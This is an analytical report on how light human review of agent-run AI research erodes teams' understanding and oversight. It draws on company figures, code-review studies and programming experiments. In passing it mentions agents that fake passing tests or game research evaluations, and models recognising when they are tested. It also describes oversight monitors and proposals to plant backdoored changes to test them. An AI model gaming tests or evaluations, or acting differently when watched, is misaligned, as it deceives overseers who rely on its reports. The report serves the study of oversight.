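# Loss of Human Understanding When Automated AI Research Is Lightly Reviewed

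## What researchers hand over, and what review used to teach them

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. They use agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, look at the output and choose a next step without waiting for a person. An automated research pipeline is a chain of agents that writes code, runs experiments and reports conclusions with little human involvement between steps. People decide what the pipeline should work on and often give its output only light review, which means they accept it after reading a summary, a test result or a small part of the whole.

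A team that only lightly reviews automated research can end up with code and conclusions that none of its members understand. Understanding here means being able to explain, without AI help, what the work does, why it was done that way, what supports its conclusions and how it could fail. Without it, people may miss errors, and anyone who investigates the work later may have to start from nothing. The risk applies to both capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able or efficient, and safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended or to find out whether they do.

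### One task, done twice

Suppose someone on a team that trains language models suspects that the training data is full of near-copies of the same documents, and wants to know whether removing them would make the model more accurate. Finding out is ordinary work, and it passes through all the stages of AI research described in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026): choosing an idea, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results.

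A researcher doing this by hand first has to decide what counts as a near-copy. She tries a rule that flags any two documents sharing 80% of their phrases. Looking through a few hundred flagged pairs, she sees that the rule throws out legal contracts with the same boilerplate but different terms, so she raises the threshold to 90%. While writing the filter, she reads the data-loading code and finds that a colleague's older filter already drops exact copies, so her experiment measures something narrower than she thought. She trains two small models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. One run crashes overnight and restarts from a saved point, and she checks whether the restart caused the model to train on some documents twice. The filtered model scores 1.2 points higher on average, but nearly all of the gain comes from one of the six tests. She writes that down and opens a pull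 request, a set of proposed code changes that the team reviews before merging. A colleague reads the code and the write-up and asks why she chose 90%. She tells him about the contracts, and the team accepts a modest conclusion.

Agents now run the experiment. The researcher types two sentences asking whether near-copies in the training data hurt accuracy. An agent picks a threshold, writes the filter, trains with and without it, restarts the run that crashes, compares the average scores and drafts a summary reporting a 1.2-point gain. A second agent checks the code for bugs. The tests pass, the researcher reads the summary, and the team accepts the conclusion.

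That conclusion may be right, and the agent may have picked a better threshold than she would have. But she learned only one number this time, whereas in the first version she learned something at every step. She does not know about the contracts, the older filter, the restart or the single test that accounts for the gain. Some of this is recorded in logs that nobody has opened. If a colleague asks next month whether the gain would hold for data with more legal text in it, she will need to read the logs or ask another agent before she can answer.

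Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar real case from engineering in *When AI builds itself* (2026). A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested environment settings one at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. An engineer who spent those days on the problem would also have learned a fair amount about how the cluster's settings affect a training job. That knowledge may not have been worth two days of work, but it becomes a problem when a team gives up such knowledge hundreds of times without ever choosing what to keep.

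People are mostly keeping the early steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's own use of coding agents into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew across all categories between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Yet in the example above, the researcher learned how far to trust the 1.2 points from everything she ran into between the question and the answer. Judging results therefore draws on knowledge that people used to pick up in the middle steps.

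### Review has two jobs

The colleague asked about the 90% threshold because he was looking for a mistake, but the answer also made him the second person on the team who knew about the contracts. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) argues that human code review generally does both for software teams, catching defects and spreading understanding of the code to people who did not write it.

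Automation can take over much of the work of finding bugs in review. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. The company's analysis of earlier claude.ai failures concluded that such a reviewer, applied to every change, would have stopped about one in three of the responsible bugs from reaching users. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but there is little reason to doubt that automated review finds bugs that good engineers missed. However, people don't learn how a change works when a program checks it for them. A team that replaces human reviewers with automated ones could therefore have fewer defects but understand its own code less, and it would normally measure only the defects.

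Researchers and their colleagues also learned about each other's work by asking for and giving help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance declined in 2026 and that one team has stopped holding sessions. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents are good at troubleshooting, and presumably they are, but help sessions also let the people who run the infrastructure hear what researchers are trying to do with it. One Anthropic employee says each small favour colleagues used to ask of each other created "a little mutual awareness", and sees every request that now goes to Claude as a lost chance to work with a person.

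### Cognitive debt, intent debt and two older ideas

Storey, who teaches at the University of Victoria, describes a student team that built a software product with AI help. In the eighth week, the team got stuck because simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, meaning messy code and hurried shortcuts that make a system harder to change later. But when Storey talked it through with them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

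She separates three debts by where each of them sits.

- Technical debt sits in the code, and it limits how a system can change.
- Cognitive debt sits in people. It is the accumulated gap between what a team's systems and results contain and what its members together understand. Some authors call it comprehension debt.
- Intent debt sits in documents, or rather in their absence: it consists of missing records of why people built or decided something as they did.

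The near-copies experiment can have cognitive and intent debt without any technical debt. The agent's filter may be clean and well tested, but nobody on the team knows about the restart, which is cognitive debt, and nobody recorded why the threshold is what it is, which is intent debt. Each makes the other worse, because newcomers cannot form a correct picture of a system without a record of its purpose, and people who do not understand the system cannot write that record. Storey also thinks that intent debt is harder to fix later. Teams can clean up messy code next year, but the reasons behind a decision become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to recover.

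The word "together" matters in the definition of cognitive debt. Since no developer ever understood the whole of a large system, Storey asks only that enough understanding exist across the team for its members to change the system safely. Programmers have always copied solutions they did not fully follow, but Storey thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice. Her article is a conceptual framework supported by a teaching anecdote and other people's studies. It offers a vocabulary and a plausible mechanism, but does not measure how much debt any research team carries.

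Storey builds on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, which the code only partly records. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, why it has the shape it has, and how a proposed change would fit. Naur doubted that a new team could rebuild the theory from just the code and documentation. He was thinking of programs whose original programmers had moved on. With an automated pipeline, there may never have been a person who had the theory.

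How much this should trouble a research team depends on whether Naur was right about records. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, written chains of reasoning and other intermediate output, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work done by a person. If people can rebuild an understanding from those records, the team only loses time later by leaving work unread. Otherwise, some of that understanding is lost permanently. The answer probably varies by type of knowledge. A log will show that a run restarted, but it will show why the agent preferred one threshold to another only if the agent recorded its true reason.

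The second of the older ideas is "intellectual debt", which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described in 2019. It builds up when people find out that something works and put off finding out why. One of his examples is aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. Zittrain worried that machine learning produces many such unexplained answers, and that they get harder to keep track of once one system's output feeds another. Intellectual debt is shared by everyone, because nobody has the explanation, whereas cognitive debt is a particular team's lack of understanding, even if the explanation is on file. AI research can create both at once. Even a team that understands its training pipeline perfectly might be unable to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does.

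Programmers stopped reading the lowest layer of their work long ago. They write in high-level languages, a compiler turns the text into machine instructions, and hardly anyone looks at those. Chan and colleagues use this comparison to suggest how automation might leave people with more control over complex work, while noting that compilers do, rarely, introduce subtle faults. The comparison holds only in part, because a compiler translates a program whose meaning the programmer has already fixed, while an agent has to settle whatever the request left open. Storey observes that today's systems accept underspecified requests, fill the gaps and return plausible results that may not be what the person intended. The two-sentence request in the example left open the threshold, the choice of tests and the handling of crashes. The more of these details a researcher specifies beforehand, the more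 an agent resembles a compiler and the less the researcher loses by not reading its code.

### Able people, readable work

Losing understanding of a particular piece of work is different from losing skill. Skills do fade with disuse, and Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this is partly why automation makes oversight harder. But a highly skilled researcher can still know nothing about a given pipeline if she has never looked inside it. Practice would restore a faded skill, but to understand the pipeline she has to spend time on it.

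Most of the work is also simple enough for people to follow. Much of the literature on supervising advanced AI deals with systems that outperform their supervisors, and Chan and colleagues do list that as a possibility, for instance if automated research came to rely on unfamiliar mathematics. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors test whether responsible staff can explain their work, and argues that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before difficulty does. The paper doesn't measure how much unread work a person could follow, but the companies' own descriptions suggest the same conclusion. OpenAI says it has now reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone who could have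 done the task in a few days can presumably understand the result in less time.

At Anthropic in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. An ordinary engineer could probably understand any one of those fixes, but reading all 800 carefully would take much of the time that delegating the work saved.

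### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues offer a way of saying when the loss becomes a danger. In their definition, people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI-generated output for errors. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight that the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, and it includes expertise as well as staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is then a subtraction:

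oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity is not in the formula because a company may have the people and tools to examine its agents' work and still decide that the examination costs too much, or neglect it. Hiring more experts raises capacity, but the gap shrinks only if someone examines the work.

Understanding is part of oversight by definition, and it is also part of the capacity for oversight. The researcher who approved the 1.2-point gain from a summary had control, since she could have rejected it, but she had little understanding on which to base her decision. Understanding also adds to capacity because what people know about a codebase today helps them examine tomorrow's changes to it. Light review can therefore widen the gap immediately and again later. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of the later effect, in which researchers with less hands-on involvement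 lose the "detailed, ground-level understanding" they need to spot errors. Demand for oversight may rise at the same time, because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day, and because faster progress raises the stakes of each decision.

Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents that take over routine coding free up hours that researchers could spend on oversight, automated monitoring can run continuously, which no human workforce would tolerate, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. Whether these effects outweigh the opposing ones is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues wrote their paper to propose measurements because so few existed. They note, for example, that nobody has good data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

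### How much the companies delegate

The companies publish figures on how much they delegate, but these are self-reported, and each company has an interest in appearing to be ahead.

| Measure | Company | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines merged to production that Claude wrote | Anthropic | over 80% | May 2026 |
| AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26% | August 2026 |
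| Agent workdays per human workday in the research organisation | OpenAI | 3.1 | mid-August 2026 |

The first figure was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers it conservative, because its attribution method misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines also come from automatic tools. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but the number of lines is close to the right measure of how much code people must either read or leave unread. The company says that human review has already become a bottleneck.

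Bodkin and colleagues, who report the 26%, say Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. They observe that the person does not have to understand what he or she approves. More than 90% of the work falls at the level called "AI collaborates" or higher. In its own September post on these measurements, Anthropic put the share that Claude leads at under 1% in February and acknowledged that it used its own models to do the rating. The steepness of the rise to 26% therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own role.

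OpenAI's ratio compares agent workdays with human workdays, counting every eight hours of agent runtime as one workday. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller. An hour of runtime may be mostly waiting for a job to finish, so the ratio does not mean that agents do three quarters of the research, but it does give a rough sense of how much there is to review. If a person needed two hours to check one agent workday, checking all of them would take a little over six hours of every eight-hour day.

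By other measures, people are still closely involved. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. People can learn from intervening, but Bodkin and colleagues caution that someone can redirect an agent purely because the output looks wrong, without understanding the code. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

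None of these figures measures whether anyone read the work, and the only evidence on that is testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote two people at OpenAI. Daniel Selsam, who has been there for almost five years, writes in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models, and adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His statement is mainly about another danger, that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon goes further, saying that there is "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one produced. Astra is OpenAI's current flagship model. Roon calls this recent, and thinks that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

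Selsam and roon are only two people at one company, and both were writing to make a point. Roon's remark, if accurate, is more worrying because the volume of work he describes leaves no alternative, whereas a researcher could quickly change the habit Selsam describes.

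## Deciding how long a task to delegate and how much of the result to read

Each time a researcher delegates to an AI agent, she decides how much work to hand over before checking on it and how much of the result to read. Both decisions depend on how much she trusts the agent. If it often misreads instructions or fakes passing tests, she will give it an hour's work and check the code. If it has behaved well for months, she may give it two days' work and read only the summary.

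### Human reading sets the pace

Writing code used to take longer than reviewing it. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that agents have reversed this, so finished work now arrives faster than people can read it. One open-source project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. A team can slow the inflow, as the maintainers of a project called Pi do by automatically closing pull requests from people they don't already trust. Or it can give in and let machines review machine-written code, leaving people to "rubber stamp in the morning".

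The queue at AI companies is probably longer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday as of November 2026. If checking each agent workday took two hours, each person would need more than eleven hours a day to keep up.

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a project takes a person 30 hours, split evenly between writing code, reviewing it and deciding what to try next. If agents take over the writing and finish almost instantly, the project takes 20 hours and goes 1.5 times as fast. If they then take over the review as well, it takes 10 hours, and the speed doubles. Each change saves ten hours, but the second gives a larger speedup because less human time remained. Pistillo and colleagues, of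 the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argue on these grounds that companies will find each remaining human step harder to justify keeping, especially while their competitors are removing theirs. They quote Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, those sessions would finish in a fifth of the time, although some of it presumably occurs while people are asleep or in meetings.

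A faster model does little about this limit, because the agent's running time was not holding the researcher up. A better-behaved model can help more, mostly by saving her reading time. She reads its work largely to catch it doing something other than what she asked, so as that becomes rarer, she finds fewer problems per hour of reading and has more reason to stop.

Yegon Kim comes close to this argument in a blog post, *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Kim's main example is a training method based on human feedback, which researchers proposed in 2017 and which became crucial to making language models useful five years later. Kim expects alignment research to contribute to automated researchers too, because research is hard to evaluate and AI systems can game the evaluation. Kim thus explains how alignment makes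 automated research possible, while Pistillo and colleagues explain why removing people makes it fast. Together, the two works imply that better behaviour saves the most time when nobody reads the output, though neither states this outright. Pistillo and colleagues also believe that companies are handing over review without having solved alignment. If so, people may be trusting agents more than they should.

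Some evidence suggests that people give an agent longer tasks as they come to trust it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious requests contributed alongside better models. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

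### Twelve weeks of one researcher's time

Suppose a researcher has 480 working hours over 12 weeks. She spends 1 hour specifying each task and 2 hours reading the result, and she understands whatever she reads. These numbers are invented to illustrate what she gives up.

| Share of results she reads | Results | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Half | 240 | 120 | 120 |
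| One in eight | 384 | 48 | 336 |
| None | 480 | 0 | 480 |

A result takes her three hours if she reads and understands it and one hour if she leaves it unread. When she reads one result in eight instead of all of them, her output rises to 2.4 times what it was, and the number of results she understands falls by 70%. For each result she gives up understanding, she has time to produce three unread ones. That may be worthwhile if the results are quick tests of settings that she will throw away next week, but it is a bad choice if her colleagues will build on them.

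Longer tasks and better behaviour help someone who has stopped reading the results much more than someone who still reads them. Suppose the agent in the same example can now do twice as much work per task, so that each task still takes 1 hour to specify but its result takes 4 hours to read. Over the 12 weeks, she gets 20% more work done than before if she reads every result, and 100% more if she reads none.

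Or suppose that one result in five used to be unusable, and a better-behaved model fixes this. If she still reads everything, she gets 160 usable results instead of 128, a gain of 25%. If she responds to the improvement by reading only one in eight, she gets 384, three times the original 128.

### When skipping a review pays

Whether a result is worth reading depends on what happens to it later. As an illustration, suppose that skipping review pays when

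p·k·c + q·L < c

where

- c is the time it takes to read the result on delivery;
- k·c is the reconstruction cost, the time someone needs to understand the work later if nobody understood it on delivery;
- p is the chance that someone will have to understand it later;
- q is the chance that it contains an error that review would have caught;
- L is the number of hours that the error would cost.

The right side is the time it takes to read the result now, and the left side is the expected time that she or somebody else will lose if she doesn't. Understanding work later usually takes longer than understanding it when it is delivered, so k is normally above 1.

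If c = 2, k = 4, p = 0.1, q = 0.02 and L = 20, the chance of having to understand the result later adds 0.8 expected hours of work, and the chance of an error adds 0.4. The total of 1.2 hours is less than the 2 hours needed to read the result now, so she should skip the review. If p is 0.3, perhaps because the result is a piece of training code that people change every month, the total is 2.8 hours and she should read it. The total is also 2.8 if p is 0.1 but L is 100, because later work depends on the result and people would have to redo it. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the break-even value of p is 0.2, so she should read any result with more than a 20% chance of needing an explanation later.

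The rule also helps with deciding how long a task to delegate. A longer task produces more to read, so c grows. It has more steps that can go wrong, so q grows, and the agent builds more work on an early mistake before anyone looks, so L grows. If all three grow in proportion to the task's length, the expected time lost to errors grows with the square of that length. A task three times as long then has c = 6, q = 0.06 and L = 60. Both sides come to 6 hours, so skipping the review no longer saves time, and she should read the results of any longer task. An agent whose error rate per hour stays the same therefore needs more review as its tasks get longer.

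People seem to do the opposite. Anthropic studied agents' actions on its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, and found that 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more independence. Some of those users may read the finished work carefully, which Anthropic would not necessarily see.

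The rule is least useful for rare, enormous errors, because nobody can estimate their probability from experience with ordinary tasks. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of wasting 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work, adds two hours to the left side, which alone would justify reading the result.

### Why people skip more than the rule allows

If the starting numbers apply to all 336 results that the researcher left unread, reading them would have taken 672 hours. Leaving them unread will lead to roughly 400 hours of later work, because people will have to reconstruct about 34 of them at 8 hours each, and about 7 will contain errors that take 20 hours each to deal with. She was right to skip them, but the later work will still take almost as long as the 12 weeks she worked.

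Skipping a review saves her time immediately, but much of the resulting work falls to whoever later has to extend the code, explain the result or find out why something broke. Suppose she expects to do a quarter of that work herself. When p is 0.3, each unread result creates an average of 2.8 hours of later work for the team, so she should spend the two hours reviewing it. But her own share is only 0.7 hours, so she still expects to save time by skipping the review.

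She also has little chance to learn what p and k are. Teams usually record when a result was merged, but they are much less likely to record that someone spent a day in March working out what a result from January meant, or that reading it in January would have avoided this. She also learns little from errors. If 2% of results contain an error that review would catch and she skips twenty reviews, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of those twenty results contained one. In that case, she could reasonably conclude that reading had been a waste of time.

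If people skip reviews partly because others will bear the consequences, holding them accountable for the result should lead them to check more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions put more effort into verifying automated advice. Ronacher similarly thinks he will remain a bottleneck as long as he is responsible for the code he ships. But formal responsibility may not be enough when there is too much to read. Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission from the AI industry that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

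### Review under load

The most detailed evidence on what happens to review as output grows comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. The study used the company's records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and its logs of who had used AI tools and when. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

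| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and to have let the remaining pull requests through. The number of pull requests with a human comment still rose, but by rough arithmetic the number without one quadrupled.

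Reviewers did not review AI-written code more lightly than other code. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Review seems to have thinned because of the volume, and it thinned for all code. Careful review did not get faster. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merging in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Overall times fell only because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

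The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if lighter review had let in many more bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points.

These merge and revert rates are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a stable merge rate means little when the company has changed its requirements for merging. He and colleagues warn that the AI label may favour safer changes, that reverts make up a smaller share when total volume grows, and that neither rate captures outages, hidden defects or code that has become hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting it, which is harder in code that nobody has read. The figures suggest that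 errors which surface quickly did not become much more common. They can't be used to estimate the rule's p or k, because a team could understand almost none of its code and still have the same revert rate. The review figures don't measure understanding directly either, since a reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without comment.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories, though maintainers may have looked at some without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects produced more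 code but received fewer human review comments per line.

By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans, even though the agents' work merged faster. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written pull requests in the popular repositories, so comment counts can mislead. But He and colleagues found slightly more comments on AI-authored work even when they counted only human comments. People evidently do engage with some of this work, and the problem is its volume.

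Nobody has published comparable records from inside an AI company. The closest figures concern staff who check agents for misbehaviour. Drawing on Anthropic's disclosures, Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50. They estimate that people review around 0.0001% or less of the platform's activity. The researchers who requested the work may read far more of it, but not as part of this safety check.

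### Justified trust or inattention

Less checking can be a sensible response to better work. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving every step and instead watching for when they need to step in. It notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some of the change may just be users adjusting a setting.

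This account of skilled supervision is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of understanding. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may work for longer in each turn, which gives the user more chances to interrupt even if she is paying no closer attention. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much. A user can notice those last problems without knowing the code.

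At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled. *When AI builds itself*, a later account from the company, says that staff had corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude steadily less often for a year, including on the most open-ended tasks. Anthropic presents this decline as evidence that the code works, and it probably is in part. However, a Claude model judges whether each session in that account succeeded, and it requires that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. If both the user and the judge overlook a mistake, the session can still count as a success.

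The number of corrections users make can't show whether their trust in an agent is justified. Suppose an agent used to get 20 tasks in 100 wrong and its users corrected all 20. A year later, they correct 5. They are right to intervene less if the agent now gets only 5 wrong, but if it still gets 20 wrong, they are missing 15. To distinguish these cases, somebody has to know how many errors the agent made.

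*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, recommends aiming for appropriate reliance, which means accepting an agent's correct output and overriding its incorrect output case by case. A team could measure this by having someone read a random sample of accepted work in full and count the errors that the original reviewer missed. The team should also count the good results that reviewers rejected, since the survey cites evidence that people who overestimate their own skill rely on AI too little. If reviewers intervene less often but still catch the same share of errors, their trust is probably justified. If that share also falls, they have stopped paying attention or have more work than they can check.

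Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray feeds. Apollo Research has a professional interest in the idea, having run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is right that human reviewers need testing too. No company has published a comparable test of human reviewers. Such a test would probably overstate how well they normally perform, because people check more carefully when they suspect a test.

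A team that passed such a test would still have a reason to read some of the work. If an agent never makes an error that review would catch, q is zero and the rule becomes to skip reading when p·k < 1. With k = 4, a researcher should read any result that she or a colleague has more than a one-in-four chance of needing to understand later.

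## Whether people understand less of the work they did not review

A researcher who has never looked at a result will struggle to explain it later. It is less clear how much understanding she loses if she took some part in the work, perhaps by writing the prompts, running the tests and skimming the code, or whether she would notice the loss. Several recent experiments measure this for programming. Most of them compare people who wrote code themselves with people who had an AI system write it, so they are better evidence about the effect of delegating than about the effect of skipping review.

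### Learning a new tool with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software developers. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones, using Trio. One randomly chosen group could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

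The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

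The average conceals a wide spread. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
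| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

By rough arithmetic, the 12 people who relied on the assistant for code or fixes averaged 33%, while the 12 who used it to understand what they were doing averaged 69%, about the same as the people who had no AI. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious ones may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin do not claim that how people used it caused the difference in scores.

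The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it did something close to careful review. They delegated as much as the four who had the assistant write everything, but they spent about four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. Two people are too few to prove much, but this is the closest the trial comes to testing review itself. The people who relied on the assistant for debugging asked more questions than those who only delegated, but they wanted it to solve the problem for them, and they had the lowest scores in the trial. This suggests that how often someone intervenes can be a misleading measure of how much they understand.

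Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme, so the company was publishing a result unfavourable to its own products. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was small and that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict what people know later. The study also doesn't quite match the question of unread research, because Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of Trio, which a developer would carry to the next project, rather than knowledge of the code each person had just delivered.

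### Finding errors in code of one's own

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested people on their own code. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short Java programming tasks. Each participant completed one task by hand and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. To keep participants from memorising the code, the researchers told them beforehand that the study was about code quality and efficiency.

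Both programs had to pass a set of tests. The experimenter then planted errors in them and in a ready-made solution to the third task, for instance by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. Participants had to find the errors without outside help.

| Code | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
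| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The times are estimates that allow for differences between tasks and participants. People understood the code they had made with AI somewhat less well, but this did not show in the test results because both programs had passed.

On tasks this small, understanding the code less well added little time. The assistant saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they then needed only half a minute longer to search the code for errors. However, they missed a fifth of the errors, compared with about a ninth in the code they had written by hand. They did not spend the saved time on checking. Ten people admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, one of them describing the process as "tests pass, zap, done", and the screen recordings show about as many test runs with AI as without.

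A researcher who reads only an agent's summary is most like a participant facing the unseen program, because she knows what she asked for but has never looked at how the agent did it. Participants missed a third of the errors in unseen programs, and 13% of the places they marked as errors were in fact correct, compared with 3% in the code they had produced with AI. They needed 55 seconds more per error than in hand-written code, while code they had produced with AI took only 9 seconds more. Prompting, pasting and fixing evidently left people with a fair amount of understanding, and most of the loss came from having no part in the work. The unseen programs contained five errors instead of four, but that could hardly explain a difference of this size.

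How well people understood the code also depended on how much they had contributed to it. They were slower to find errors when more of the final code came straight from the assistant, and when they had copied the task description into the prompt instead of writing the request themselves. People who did both had especially poor results. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it fits what Shen and Tamkin saw in their recordings.

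Part of the advantage of hand-written code came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of its errors because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for the code made with AI. Five of them also thought their earlier mistakes had taught them where to look. Oertel and colleagues argue that memory and comprehension both help people work on a system later, which is true, but a memory of one line from half an hour ago is unlikely to last for months.

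The assistant was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that never solved one of the three tasks at the first attempt when the researchers tried it beforehand, so participants had to step in. With a stronger model, they would have less to correct and might learn less. Oertel and colleagues also consider that a stronger model might instead write code that is closer to what people expect and therefore easier to follow.

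### Explaining why the code is as it is

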